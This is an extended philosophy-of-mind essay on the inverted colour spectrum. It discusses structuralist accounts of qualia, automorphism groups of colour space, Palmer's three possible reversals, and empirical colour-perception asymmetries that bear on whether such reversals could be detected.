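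Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, argue that structuralist accounts of computation face the same indeterminacy as *i* and −*i*. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if it stands for "false". The pattern of inputs and outputs does not determine which of these it computes, though an engineer can still measure which voltage is high and which is low. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualities thinks that red and green similarly differ in a way that their relations do not capture, whereas a structuralist about qualities thinks there is no such further difference to measure.

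### What people can refer to in each other's experience

Kleiner (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, uses automorphisms to work out how much one person's reports can convey to another. He calls an aspect of experience non-collatable if there is no reasonable way to establish whether two people have the same one. His main example is colour. Two people can agree to call the clear sky "blue", check that they are seeing the same wavelengths and perhaps find similar groups of neurons active in their brains. He argues that none of this would establish that the sky looks the same to both.

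People can, however, compare the relations among their colours, such as which ones are similar. Kleiner therefore supposes that everyone labels their own qualities from a shared set of labels, so that the relations among the labels match the relations among the qualities. Given one labelling that works, the others are exactly those produced by applying an automorphism to it. The automorphism group thus measures how freely people can relabel their experiences, and a listener can learn from a single label only which orbit the quality belongs to.

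In the unmarked square, someone who hears "A" learns nothing about which quality occurred, because all four corners share an orbit. A report of two different corners in succession is more informative. Of the twelve possible ordered pairs, eight are neighbours and four are opposites, and no automorphism turns a pair of one kind into a pair of the other. Someone who hears "A, then C" therefore learns that two opposite qualities occurred, but not which two. If people can identify some quality across subjects, Kleiner adds a relation that singles it out, as paint singles out a corner.

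In the abstract of a talk, *Qualitative Structure, Automorphism Groups and Private Language*, Kleiner concludes that only the part of the space that the automorphism group leaves unchanged has a well-defined referent, and that individual elements do not. If so, the hypothesis that some brain activity occurs whenever people experience green would have a definite meaning across subjects only if every automorphism left green unchanged. He argues that a study comparing brain activity with standardised colour labels measures how the brain responds to wavelengths, which is a different topic.

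How much this restricts us depends on the symmetry of the space. If human colour space is rigid, every orbit has one member, so each label picks out one position. Even then, we can infer that people who share a position share a quality only if we assume, as Kleiner does when he sets up the colour example, that they all have the same set of possible colour experiences. Otherwise, two people might have identically arranged spaces containing entirely different qualities. Rigidity would not rule this out, because no automorphism relates one person's qualities to the other's.

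Kleiner thinks there is a fact, for the person having the experience, about which member of the orbit it is, and that science should try to explain this fact. He proposes theories that link individual qualities to physical states and remain valid under relabelling, much as general relativity does under changes of coordinates. Carnap's reply to the person who is in one town and not the other would apply here too. A subject with the opposite quality may report the "fact for the subject" in the same words.

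### The hole argument

Liu (2024), in *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia*, denies that there is any such further fact, by comparison with physics. Gottfried Leibniz argued against Isaac Newton's absolute space by supposing that God had swapped east and west when creating the world. All the distances between bodies would have been the same, so God could have had no reason to prefer either arrangement. Leibniz inferred that the two supposed arrangements were really the same one.

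The hole argument, which misled Albert Einstein in 1913, concerns general relativity. The theory models the universe as a collection of spacetime points with two fields spread over them, one for distances and durations and the other for matter and energy. If a pair of fields satisfies the theory's equations, so does the pair produced by smoothly sliding both fields across the points within a limited region, the "hole", and leaving everything outside it unchanged. A galaxy that passes through a point E in the first model may miss E in the second, but every measurable distance and every meeting between galaxies is the same in both. Anyone who thinks E exists in its own right must conclude that what happens outside the hole does not determine what happens inside it. The usual response is that both models describe the same situation and differ only by a "gauge" transformation, a change in the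 description with no counterpart in the world.

Liu compares the inverted spectrum to Leibniz's exchange, and a small shift of all the qualities to the hole argument. Believing in qualities in addition to the geometry of colour space is then like believing in spacetime points in addition to the fields. Liu concludes that neither qualities nor spacetime points exist in themselves.

Leibniz's exchange requires a symmetry, which empty Euclidean space provides because it is the same in every direction. But the hole argument works even in a spacetime with no symmetry, because distances move along with the matter. The corresponding change in colour would carry the relations to new qualities, so that red kept its intrinsic character but took on, say, all the resemblances that orange used to have. Clark found this kind of inversion inconceivable. Asymmetries in colour space don't rule it out, so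 a structuralist must instead argue, as Clark does, that a quality could not keep its identity while losing its resemblances.

Mathematics alone cannot settle whether a transformation is merely gauge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hole Argument as a Template for Analyzing Gauge Freedoms* gives the example of flat planes in three-dimensional space, which map perfectly onto one another but are still different planes. The entry suggests two signs that a transformation is gauge: nothing observable changes, and the laws cannot determine which of the two versions occurs. Adding the same constant to a gravitational potential everywhere shows both signs, since the forces on bodies remain the same.

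It is debatable whether inversion meets either of them. An undetectable inversion changes nothing that other people can observe, but someone who believes in intrinsic qualities will say that people observe their own experiences. They may also hold that laws connect brain states with particular qualities and so determine which quality occurs. The analogy therefore makes it respectable to treat an inversion as no change at all, but it gives an opponent who rejects the comparison between hues and spacetime points little reason to accept it.

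Liu offers some evidence that people perceive differences between colours rather than colours themselves. People can barely distinguish lights of 550 and 554 nanometres side by side, and cannot tell which one they are seeing when shown only one. In experiments in the 1950s, people could distinguish about 150 pure spectral colours but identify only about 15. These results are a good reason to doubt that anyone recognises exact shades. They are weaker evidence about red and green, which inversion arguments usually swap, because most people easily recognise those colours without comparing them to others.

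### Merging, accepting or adding

A structuralist faced with a symmetrical quality space can merge the positions in each orbit. This preserves the principle that the same relations mean the same quality, but it gives the wrong number of qualities. The four hues of the square would become one, and the distance between red and green would become a distance from a hue to itself. But anyone looking at a red patch next to a green one can see that the hues differ. Button has a subtler proposal for mathematical structures whose positions even weak discernibility cannot separate. On this proposal, the positions in such structures are not real objects, and statements about the structures are shorthand for statements about every system that has the right pattern and is built out of a structure whose positions do differ. Applied to hues, this would make talk of the quality space shorthand for talk about,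 say, systems of brain states arranged in a certain way, and the qualities themselves would not exist.

Alternatively, a structuralist can accept that some qualities are distinct but have no identifying description. Button's worry about how we could know the number of such things is less pressing here than in graph theory, because people can see that red and green are two qualities. Exchanging them would produce no new situation, just as exchanging two isolated nodes produces no new graph. But Clark wanted to define orange, and in a symmetrical space his method would define only an orbit that contains orange. Also, if Invert and Nonvert share a symmetrical space, there may be no fact about whether tomatoes give them the same quality or opposite ones. This is the Frege–Schlick view restricted to members of the same orbit, and many people will find it hard to believe that this question has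 no answer.

The remaining option is to add relations until the space is rigid, as painting corners does for the square. *Logical aspects of quantum (non-)individuality* (2008) reports that, in standard set theory, every structure can be extended to a rigid one. For colour, the added relations might include which hues look mixed, which look warm, or which stimuli produce each hue.

Relations can always be added to a structure, so a structuralist needs some reason to think that the added ones belong to experience. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, by Kleiner and Ludwig, shows that the same set of qualities can have two incompatible structures if we require only that the items in a structure correspond to qualities and that its axioms hold. They propose that a structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes in exactly those variations that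 fail to preserve the structure. By this standard, numbering the hues from one to four would make the square rigid without describing anything about the hues. Warmth is a better candidate, because people report that some colours look warm.

A relation to another set of qualities may also fail to break the symmetry. Suppose that red looks warm and green looks cool. If warm and cool are interchangeable, one can exchange red with green and warm with cool at the same time and preserve the link between colour and warmth. Wittgenstein's speaker, to whom the coals look cold and the sky warm, describes such a double exchange. The added relation can break the symmetry only if something else distinguishes warm from cool, such as a connection to pain or to what the person does next.

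Linking qualities to stimuli breaks the symmetry, because tomatoes and grass are different stimuli, but the relations that fix a quality then extend beyond the quality space. Adding other features of experience also raises a problem, because people may differ in them. If looking warm is part of what makes a quality red, then someone to whom tomatoes look cool does not have the red quality, even if all her hues are arranged exactly like everyone else's.

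## Which inversions the human colour solid allows

The symmetry of human colour space depends on which relations one counts. In 1999 the vision scientist Stephen Palmer added the relations one at a time and worked out which exchanges of colours survived each addition. He used a behavioural standard, under which an exchange survives if someone who had lived with it from birth would answer as everyone else does when asked to compare colours, describe their mixtures and name them.

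### Similarity on a plain circle

The first case considers only hue, with resemblance as the only relation. When people rate how alike pairs of hues look, their ratings fit roughly onto a circle. A perfect circle has far more symmetries than the square of four hues, because rotating it through any angle or reflecting it across any diameter keeps every pair of hues the same distance apart.

One of these reflections is the literal inverted spectrum, which flips the rainbow end to end, swapping red with violet and yellow with blue. Its axis on the circle runs from green to the purple midway between red and violet. The reflection leaves that purple unchanged and swaps the redder purples with the bluer ones.

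Suppose Invert has seen things this way since birth. Someone shows her a red chip, an orange chip and a green chip, and asks which two look most alike. The red and orange chips give her the qualities that Nonvert gets from violet and indigo, and the green chip gives her the same quality it gives Nonvert. Violet and indigo resemble each other more than either resembles green, so she picks the red and orange chips, just as Nonvert does. Their answers would also match for any other three chips, so experimenters who could ask only about resemblance could not detect her inversion.

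### Unmixed hues

They would detect her inversion by asking about mixtures, as with the 45-degree turn. The red chip gives her the quality that Nonvert gets from violet, which looks to him like blue with some red in it, so the chip looks like a mixture to her. She gets the red quality from violet things and the blue quality from yellow things, and she learned her colour words from the same flowers and fruit as everyone else. If asked which colours the red chip looks like a mixture of, she should therefore give the odd answer "violet and yellow".

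This assumes that she reports how the chip looks to her instead of repeating what she has heard others say about red. If she does, an undetectable exchange must send unmixed, or unique, hues to unique hues. The four unique hues are a quarter turn apart on the Natural Colour System's circle, so the exchanges that meet this condition are the symmetries of a square. Leaving out the identity, these are three rotations and four reflections. Two of the reflections have axes through opposite unique hues, and the other two have axes through the binary hues halfway between adjacent unique hues.

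One example is a quarter turn, which makes red things look yellow to Invert, yellow things green, green things blue and blue things red. Orange things look yellowish green, which is also a mixture, so Invert's answers about the composition of colours match Nonvert's. Opponent pairs also remain opposed, since Invert never sees a yellowish blue, just as Nonvert never sees a reddish green.

Anyone who agrees with Arstila that the unique–binary distinction lacks support will think this step rules out no inversions. The reversed rainbow still fails, however, because it exchanges yellow with blue, which differ in more than hue.

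### Lightness

Vivid yellow is lighter than vivid red and green, which are lighter than vivid blue. People could therefore detect the half turn that completed Locke's story of the violet and the marigold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Invert would judge that the most saturated shades she calls "blue" are lighter than the most saturated shades she calls "yellow", while everyone around her would say the opposite. So Locke was wrong to think that nobody could discover the difference, at least if his two men are otherwise normal and the exchange is a rotation of the hue circle.

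Quarter turns around the lightness axis fail for the same reason. One puts green in yellow's place and the other puts red there, but the most vivid green and the most vivid red are both darker than the most vivid yellow. Of the seven exchanges, only the reflection that swaps red with green passes, because it leaves yellow and blue in place.

An inversion could also reverse lightness, so that white things look black and black things look white. Each of the eight ways of mapping the hues, including leaving them unchanged, can occur with lightness kept or reversed, which makes sixteen combinations.

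| Change to the hues | Lightness kept | Lightness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Identity | Fails |
| Quarter turn, in either direction | Fails | Fails |
| Half turn | Fails | Survives |
| Red ↔ green | Survives | Fails |
| Yellow ↔ blue | Fails | Survives |
| Red ↔ yellow, green ↔ blue | Fails | Fails |
| Red ↔ blue, green ↔ yellow | Fails | Fails |

A combination works only if the vivid colour in yellow's place is still light and the one in blue's place is still dark. Three inversions meet this condition, the same three that Palmer identified. The half turn is one of them, but only if black and white are also exchanged.

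### The three remaining reversals

Under the *red–green reversal*, tomatoes look green and grass looks red, while lemons, the sky, snow and coal look the same as before. The *blue–yellow reversal* exchanges blue with yellow and black with white. Lemons look blue, a clear sky looks yellow, and snow looks black, but a vivid red tomato still looks red. The *complete reversal* exchanges all three pairs, so the world would look something like a colour negative. Locke's men could differ in either of the last two ways. If a violet looks yellow to one of them, snow must look black to him, which Locke does not mention.

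The three reversals are easier to compare with coordinates. Let *r* run from −1 for green to 1 for red, *b* from −1 for yellow to 1 for blue, and *l* from −1 for black to 1 for white. Then a colour (*r*, *b*, *l*) moves as follows:

- red–green reversal: (−*r*, *b*, *l*)
- blue–yellow reversal: (*r*, −*b*, −*l*)
- complete reversal: (−*r*, −*b*, −*l*)

The signs of *b* and *l* always change together. If only one of them changed, yellow would end up dark or blue would end up light.

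Any two of these reversals, done one after the other, produce the third. Take a light orange at (½, −½, ½). The red–green reversal moves it to (−½, −½, ½), a light yellowish green. The blue–yellow reversal then moves that to (−½, ½, −½), a dark turquoise, where the complete reversal would have sent the orange in one step. The complete reversal followed by the red–green one changes the sign of *r* twice, so only *b* and *l* end up reversed, as in the blue–yellow reversal. Doing any of the three twice returns every colour to its original place.

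The three reversals and the identity therefore form a group. If two of the reversals preserve some set of relations, the third must preserve it too, because it amounts to applying the other two in succession. So any discovery about colour that ruled out one reversal would also rule out at least one of the others.

If the colour solid really had these symmetries, a structuralist could use relations to define only one colour uniquely, middle grey at (0, 0, 0), which every reversal leaves unchanged. Light orange shares its orbit with light yellowish green, dark turquoise and dark purple, so a description in terms of relations would fit all four. Vivid red shares its orbit only with vivid green.

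The symmetries are only approximate. The sixteen combinations were tested against a few landmarks, and colours that match on those can differ in other ways. For example, people can tell apart more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, which counts against the red–green reversal. Palmer next looked at how people sort colours into categories.

### Colour terms

In 1969 the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that languages draw their basic colour terms from a small shared set. A basic term is a simple word that applies to things of all kinds and does not name a variety of some other colour. "Red" is a basic term, but "crimson" is not, because crimson is a kind of red, and "blond" is not, because it applies mainly to hair. English has eleven basic terms.

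Kay and Chad McDaniel later sorted basic colour terms into three groups. Primary terms name black, white and the four unique hues. Derived terms name colours where two primaries overlap, such as orange (red and yellow) and pink (red and white). Composite terms cover several primaries, as Vietnamese *xanh* covers green and blue. Some languages have only two basic terms, one for white and the warm colours and one for black and the cool colours.

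All three reversals map primary colours to primary colours, so we cannot detect them from the primary terms. Palmer checked what happens to the derived and composite terms. In the table, "none" means that none of the basic terms names the result.

| Term | Covers | Red–green reversal | Blue–yellow reversal | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | red and yellow | green and yellow: none | red and blue: purple | green and blue: none |
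| Purple | red and blue | green and blue: none | red and yellow: orange | green and yellow: none |
| Pink | red and white | green and white: none | red and black: none | green and black: none |
| Brown | yellow and black | brown | blue and white: light blue | blue and white: light blue |
| Grey | black and white | grey | grey | grey |
| Warm | red or yellow | green or yellow: none | red or blue: none | green or blue: cool |
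| Cool | green or blue | red or blue: none | green or yellow: none | red or yellow: warm |

Light blue counts as a match for brown because Russian has a basic term for it, *goluboi*. English has no basic term for light blue, so an English speaker might count brown as another failure for the two reversals that move it.

The red–green reversal maps orange to yellowish green and purple to turquoise, neither of which has a basic term. The blue–yellow reversal exchanges orange with purple, which both have basic terms, but it turns pink into dark red, which has none of its own, and splits up the warm and cool groups. The complete reversal exchanges the warm group with the cool group but maps orange, purple and pink to colours without basic terms of their own.

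Pink is enough to eliminate all three inversions, because this mixture of red and white has its own basic term, while light green, dark red and dark green do not. If having its own category is part of what it is like to see pink, that fact makes Palmer's idealised colour solid rigid, much as painting two corners different colours does for the square. Composite terms provide weaker evidence. Shuswap, a language of British Columbia, has been a well-known exception since the 1980s, when Robert MacLaury described its single category for yellow and green. If that category is counted, the red–green reversal would map the warm group onto an existing category, but there would still be no match for the cool group.

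Much then depends on whether people have a word for pink because of how pink looks. Palmer said he knew of no behavioural data tying the derived and composite terms to experience rather than to language. In his published commentary on Palmer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block suggests that something in the human genome may make people willing to name light red but not light green. Other people with similar or even identical visual experiences could still find the two equally natural to name. If so, the word "pink" reflects naming habits, and the experience of pink might have no feature that the experience of light green lacks.

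Ordinary naming could not settle this anyway. A girl with the red–green reversal grows up hearing pumpkins called "orange" and learns to call them that, although they look yellowish green to her. Experimenters would have to show that she finds the category harder to learn or use than other children do, without being misled by the vocabulary she already has. Infants and speakers of languages with few colour terms would be better subjects. Other evidence might not involve words, such as the way yellow seems to change character when it darkens to brown, or a feeling of warmth that does not come from associations with fire.

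### The isomorphism constraint

Palmer then asked what behaviour could reveal about any difference in colour experience, including differences that are not rearrangements of familiar colours. His answer, which he called the isomorphism constraint, is that behavioural methods can determine only the structure of someone's colour experiences. Behaviour therefore cannot distinguish two people whose experiences are isomorphic, meaning that they match one to one with every relation preserved.

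His case for the constraint starts from behavioural tests. When people match two lights, pick the odd chip out, rate a resemblance or say whether a hue looks mixed, their answers depend on how their colour experiences relate to one another. If two people's experiences are isomorphic, each relation that guides one person's answer has a counterpart that guides the other's, so they answer alike. Otherwise, some relation holds for one person but not the other, and a suitable test should reveal the difference, as a simple sorting task reveals red–green colour blindness.

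The second half of that argument is less secure than the first. It holds only if every relation among experiences affects some possible behaviour, which Rosenthal's doubts about similarity judgements give reason to question. It also depends on people reporting candidly. The Invert with the reversed rainbow could learn that people call red unmixed and say the same, regardless of how red looks to them.

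Even if pink, brown and the rest made human colour space perfectly rigid, two people could still have identically arranged spaces containing entirely different qualities, and behaviour could not reveal the difference.

Palmer thought that biology might take science beyond structure. The most promising experiments, in his view, would intervene in one person's visual system and ask that person whether colours now looked different. Because the subject can compare the experiences before and after, experimenters could learn which biological changes alter them. Applying the finding to someone else would require assuming that the same biology produces the same experience in both people, and no comparison between the two could check that. Palmer therefore thought that objective knowledge of another person's experience was probably impossible.

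He also argued that structure is not enough for any experience at all. One of his examples was the Color Machine, an imagined device that handles colours as people do but supposedly doesn't experience them. The other was the Color Room, modelled on John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person follows rules for manipulating symbols without understanding what they mean. If such systems have the right relations but no experiences, then functionalism leaves something out.

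*Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a commentary by the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, accepts that the constraint sets plausible limits on what third-person evidence can explain. Van Gulick denies that this is a problem for functionalists, because they argue for such limits themselves. He also thinks that neither the Color Machine nor the Color Room supports the claim that experience could be absent.

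A structuralist can accept the constraint, because it concerns evidence and structural individuation concerns what qualities are. Palmer therefore needs some other reason to believe in facts that structure does not fix. The two imagined systems might provide one, but only for a reader who already finds it obvious that they experience nothing.

Van Gulick's other objection is that colour experience depends on relations outside colour space as well as within it. This could matter a good deal for the two reversals that exchange black and white. Bright light dazzles people and can hurt, and in the dark they bump into furniture. Someone with the complete reversal would find the painful glare black and the unlit room white. If an experience is one of white partly because of its connection to glare, then the exchange breaks a relation even though it preserves every distance in the colour solid.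 Palmer could accept this and apply his constraint to the larger structure, which would include pain, movement and whatever else colours are connected to. Fewer exchanges would satisfy the constraint, but behaviour would still reveal only how the parts of that structure are related.

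## Measured asymmetries in human colour experience

The red–green, blue–yellow and complete reversals all pass a test that compares only a few landmark colours. Vision scientists have measured many more relations among colours, and most are asymmetric, but an asymmetric relation does not always expose a reversal. Suppose that people make allowances for blue tints because they have learned that shadows under a clear sky are bluish. A woman born with the blue–yellow reversal would learn to make allowances for the same tints, although they look yellowish to her, so nobody would notice her reversal.

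An asymmetry reveals that a person's spectrum is inverted only if it is tied to the colour qualities, so that inverting them makes it appear with different stimuli than in other people. It therefore matters whether an asymmetry comes from experience itself or from the eye, language or the environment.

### Steps between hues

People can tell apart more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. The Munsell circle reflects this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it spaces five hues equally: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Purple lies between blue and red, so that stretch takes up two fifths of the circle, and each of the others takes up one fifth.

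A different measure gives a similar result. In *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, observers chose their unique hues from a ring of lights whose cone signals all differed equally from those of grey. The table gives the average angles between their choices and shows where each reversal would move each stretch of hues.

| Stretch | Share of Munsell circle | Angle on the ring of lights | Red–green reversal | Blue–yellow reversal | Complete reversal |
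|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red to yellow | one fifth | 57.5° | green to yellow | red to blue | green to blue |
| Yellow to green | one fifth | 72.5° | yellow to red | blue to green | blue to red |
| Green to blue | one fifth | 80.3° | red to blue | green to yellow | red to yellow |
| Blue to red | two fifths | 149.7° | blue to green | yellow to red | yellow to green |

Munsell's hues do not exactly match the unique hues, so the fifths are approximate. But every reversal still maps the stretch from blue to red onto one about half as long.

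The complete reversal would be detectable. Suppose, for illustration, that Nonvert can tell apart 40 hues between blue and red but only 20 between yellow and green. Under the reversal, the 40 purplish hues must give Invert the qualities that Nonvert gets from the 20 yellowish greens. Some of the 40 must then share a quality, so Invert will fail to distinguish some purplish hues that Nonvert can tell apart.

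The argument assumes that Invert has only the qualities that humans usually have. A defender of inversion could suppose that she has 40 yellowish greens, more finely graded than any that Nonvert experiences, so that her behaviour would be normal. But Rosenthal's account is based on counting steps, so a stretch with 40 steps and the right neighbours would be the stretch from blue to red.

Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding*, investigated where such differences arise. Ten observers viewed patterns whose stripes differed only in hue, and adjusted the hue difference in one pattern until it looked as large as that in a greenish pattern. The matching hue difference was on average about 16 degrees smaller than in the greenish pattern around yellow, and about 7 degrees smaller around blue. The researchers also recorded electrical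 responses from the back of the head, over the visual cortex. As the hue difference increased, these responses grew fastest around yellow. Macyczko and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry probably arises early in cortical processing rather than from learning colour categories, though they allow that feedback from later areas could produce it.

These results concern how quickly hue changes as the light changes, which could be uneven even if the qualities themselves were perfectly symmetrical. Stronger evidence against a reversal is that yellow covers a narrow range even in the Munsell system, which is meant to equalise the perceived steps. An early origin also makes the electrical responses a poor test for inversion, because if Invert's eyes and early visual cortex are normal, her responses to the stripes will be normal too, whatever the stripes look like to her.

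### Maps of the whole space

Hong and colleagues mapped thresholds for every direction of change within a plane of equally luminous colours. Around each colour, they drew an ellipse enclosing the colours that people could not reliably tell from it. The ellipses tended to point towards the grey of the background, and thresholds were low near that grey. A perfectly symmetrical space could also have this pattern, since all three reversals leave middle grey in place. The ellipses would count against a reversal only if those on one side of grey differed from those on the other.

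Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, found differences of this kind using steps larger than just noticeable differences (JNDs). Eight observers, including the four authors, saw a disc inside a ring of one of 35 reference colours. They changed the disc's colour until it looked notably different in quality from the ring, then reversed direction, and repeated this along seven lines through each reference colour. The colours around each reference that did not look notably different from it formed a region, or "grain". Observers disagreed about how big a difference had to be to count as notable, and their typical grain diameters varied about fourfold, but they largely agreed on which grains were larger.

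A display's full range of colours holds roughly 1,000 to 2,000 grains, each spanning about ten threshold steps in each of three dimensions. Each grain therefore contains about a thousand discriminable colours, so this count is compatible with an earlier estimate of 2.28 million discriminable colours.

Grains grew steadily larger from black to white. This rules out the two reversals that exchange black with white only if the display's own scale fixes the middle grey. If the middle is instead the grey with as many steps below it as above it, the greys can be exchanged around that point. A line of greys is always symmetrical around this middle, however unevenly its steps correspond to amounts of light.

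Colours other than grey are a bigger problem for the reversals. From the centre of the display's range, grains grew faster towards blue than towards yellow, towards cyan than towards red, and towards green than towards purple. The cool part of the range therefore contains fewer distinct steps than the warm part, and the complete reversal would exchange the two. The difference between yellow and blue also counts against the blue–yellow reversal, because the display's vivid yellow is light and its vivid blue is dark, as that reversal requires. The evidence against the red–green reversal is less direct, because that reversal would send purple to turquoise rather than to green.

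One weakness of this comparison is that the range ends at the limits of the display rather than those of vision. Koenderink and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may reflect how natural light and surfaces usually vary, but they leave open whether the environment or a specific neural mechanism explains it.

### Large differences

A common proposal is that the perceived difference between two colours equals the number of threshold steps along the shortest path between them. This holds only if small differences add up to large ones. The map made by Hong and colleagues could help to test the proposal, but there is already evidence against it. Bujack and colleagues argued in 2022 that colour differences have diminishing returns, so that a large difference looks smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for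 suprathreshold judgments* describes their experiment, in which they collected 250 to 300 online responses to each of 320 sets of three colours. Predicting these judgements required both a scale for the colours and a correction for the size of the difference.

Diminishing returns alone would not rule out an inversion. If a difference of 20 steps always looked 15 times as large as a difference of one step, wherever in the space it occurred, any exchange that preserved the number of steps would also preserve the apparent differences. The inversion would face a problem only if equal numbers of steps looked unequal in different parts of the space.

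*Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) reports that, over half of the hue circle, sensitivity to barely visible differences and sensitivity to larger ones followed roughly opposite trends. The largest differences also produced the most pronounced peaks in sensitivity. If this holds generally, an exchange of colours must preserve judged dissimilarity as well as the number of barely visible steps between colours. Clark's map, which is based on similarity, could then have different symmetries from Rosenthal's, which is based on discrimination.

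### Brown and pink

Yellow seems to become a new colour, brown, when it darkens, whereas dark blue still looks blue. This contrast counts against swapping yellow and blue while keeping lightness the same, but lightness had already ruled out that swap. The blue–yellow and complete reversals turn brown into light blue, so the question is whether light blue differs from vivid blue as strikingly as brown differs from yellow. Most English speakers would probably say it doesn't, which counts against both reversals, though Russian speakers, who have a separate word for light blue (*goluboi*), may be less sure. The red–green reversal leaves pure dark yellow unchanged but turns reddish browns into olive.

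Pink seems to have no counterpart among the pale greens, which raises a similar problem for swapping red and green. *The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"*, a textbook essay from Oxford University Press, asks whether we could identify someone with inverted experiences by their responses to pink. It cites a visual search experiment as evidence that pink is special.

*Color Channels, Not Color Appearance or Color Categories, Guide Visual Search* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which people looked for a pale target among white and vividly coloured items. The researchers equated how different the targets looked from the other items. People still found the easiest reddish targets hundreds of milliseconds faster than the hardest targets, which were purplish. But the advantage did not apply to everything called "pink", since people were slow to find many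 of the colours they would call pink.

Search speed is an unpromising test for the red–green reversal. As their paper's title indicates, Lindsey and colleagues attribute the faster search for pale reddish targets to the channels that carry colour signals rather than to how the colours look. If they are right, an Invert with ordinary channels would also find these targets quickly, even though they look pale green to her. The test would detect her inversion only if the speed came from the experience of pink.

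To study colour categories without words, Skelton and colleagues (2017) repeatedly showed infants of four to six months one hue, then measured whether they treated another as new. The infants grouped the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Purple alone would break all three symmetries, because the reversals would turn it into turquoise, orange or yellowish green, none of which formed its own group. But the boundaries between the groups partly followed the signals that the eye sends to the brain, so an Invert with normal eyes might form the same groups. Macyczko and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that found no such categories in macaque monkeys, whose early colour processing closely resembles ours. They take this to suggest that categories depend more on concepts and language than on the senses.

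### Tints that pass for white

Winkler, Spillmann and colleagues (2015), in *Asymmetries in blue-yellow color perception and in the color of 'the dress'*, found that people accept much stronger tints of blue than of yellow as white or grey. Their best-known example is a photograph of a striped dress that circulated online in 2015. Of 87 students, 45 per cent called its lighter stripes white and 44 per cent called them blue. When the researchers replaced the hues with their opposites, 94 per cent called the stripes yellow or gold, and nobody called them white. In a second group of 80, many people still called the stripes white when the researchers kept the original hue but tripled its strength. Reversing the hues in a picture of silver coins also makes the coins look gold.

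The range of tints people called white was far wider than the smallest difference they could detect between two whites, so they were not failing to see the blue. The effect also occurred with plain patches, but only when they were lighter or darker than the background. It therefore counts against swapping blue and yellow, whether or not black and white are swapped too, and so against both the blue–yellow reversal and the complete reversal.

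Winkler and colleagues explain the effect as an inference about lighting. Light from the sky and in shadows tends to be bluish, so the visual system attributes blue tints to the light and yellow tints to the object. If people learn this from their surroundings, the effect would not expose someone born with the blue–yellow reversal, for the reason given at the start. It would expose her if evolution had tied the inference to how the brain handles the blue quality itself. The experiments do not distinguish these possibilities, because all the participants grew up with blue skies.

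### Warm and cool

Most people see red and yellow as warm, and blue and green as cool. The philosopher C. L. Hardin has suggested that this is more than a learned association with temperature. If he is right, all three reversals fail, because each maps at least one warm hue to a cool one. If people learn the association from fire and ice, Invert will learn it too, and will call flames warm whatever colour they appear to her.

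In *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, 25 observers rated 36 hues on a seven-point scale from very cool to very warm, at three levels of luminance. Nineteen of them rated the hues consistently along a single dimension, and their ratings hardly changed with luminance. The other six showed no consistent pattern, which is a problem for the view that warmth helps to make red the quality it is.

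For lights that differ equally from grey in their cone signals, a standard model of colour appearance predicts the least saturation at the warmest and coolest hues and the most at the boundaries between warm and cool. This links the distinction to perception, as one would expect on Hardin's view. But because the warmest and coolest hues both have low saturation, saturation doesn't distinguish warm from cool, and the complete reversal could exchange the two without changing the pattern. The researchers suggest that vision may have adapted to the colours that people encounter or attend to most.

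*Do we feel colours?*, a 2025 review of research on colour and emotion, reports that all known languages have more basic colour categories for warm colours than for cool ones, and that "green" and "blue" together cover half of colour space. The review attributes this to a greater need to talk about warm colours. Such a need would depend on which objects matter to people, and Invert lives among the same objects as everyone else.

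### Whether the unique hues are special

The argument that narrowed the possible inversions to three depends on the assumption that red, yellow, green and blue look unmixed in a way that other hues do not. One classic source of support is the hue-cancellation experiment of the 1950s, in which Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson measured how much of one coloured light it took to cancel the redness, greenness, blueness or yellowness of another. *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* (2023) reports that simple artificial networks produce similar results even when they contain no opponent stage. On this account, the results come from the eye's receptors and the choice of cancelling lights, and are weak evidence of how the brain then represents colour.

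Jenny Bosten and Alice Boehm (2014) tested the unique hues more directly. They asked one group to rate how much red, yellow, green and blue they saw in a series of colours, and another group to rate the same colours for orange, lime, teal and purple. The two groups gave largely equivalent results, though the second task should have been much harder to do consistently if only the first four hues were basic. In a second experiment, changing the colour words in the instructions shifted which hue people picked as unmixed.

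Bevil Conway and colleagues (2023) reject the opponent theory both as a description of how colours look and as an account of how the brain processes them. They argue that colour categories reflect what people need colour for. Webster (2019), in *Blue and Yellow in the World and the Brain*, finds no clear sign that blue and yellow correspond to special states in the neural code, although the two hues may seem purer than others.

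On the other side, *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* (2013) argues that the unique hues have a physiological basis, citing correlations with cone sensitivities. The early brain response that Forder and colleagues found also favours some distinction between unique hues and others. But neither result shows that orange looks like a mixture in a way that red does not. Bosten and Boehm's experiments address that question more directly, and they make it risky to base an argument about inversion on unique hues.

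If these hues are not special, an exchange no longer has to send red to another unmixed hue. Every rotation and reflection of the hue circle is again a candidate, including the 45-degree turn. Lightness still rules out nearly all of them. Among the most vivid colours, lightness falls from yellow to blue along both sides of the circle, through red on one side and green on the other. An exchange that preserves lightness must therefore leave yellow and blue in place and swap the two sides. One that reverses lightness must swap yellow with blue, and can either keep the sides in place or also swap them. These are versions of the same three reversals, except that red need not go exactly to green in the first and third, or stay exactly red in the second.

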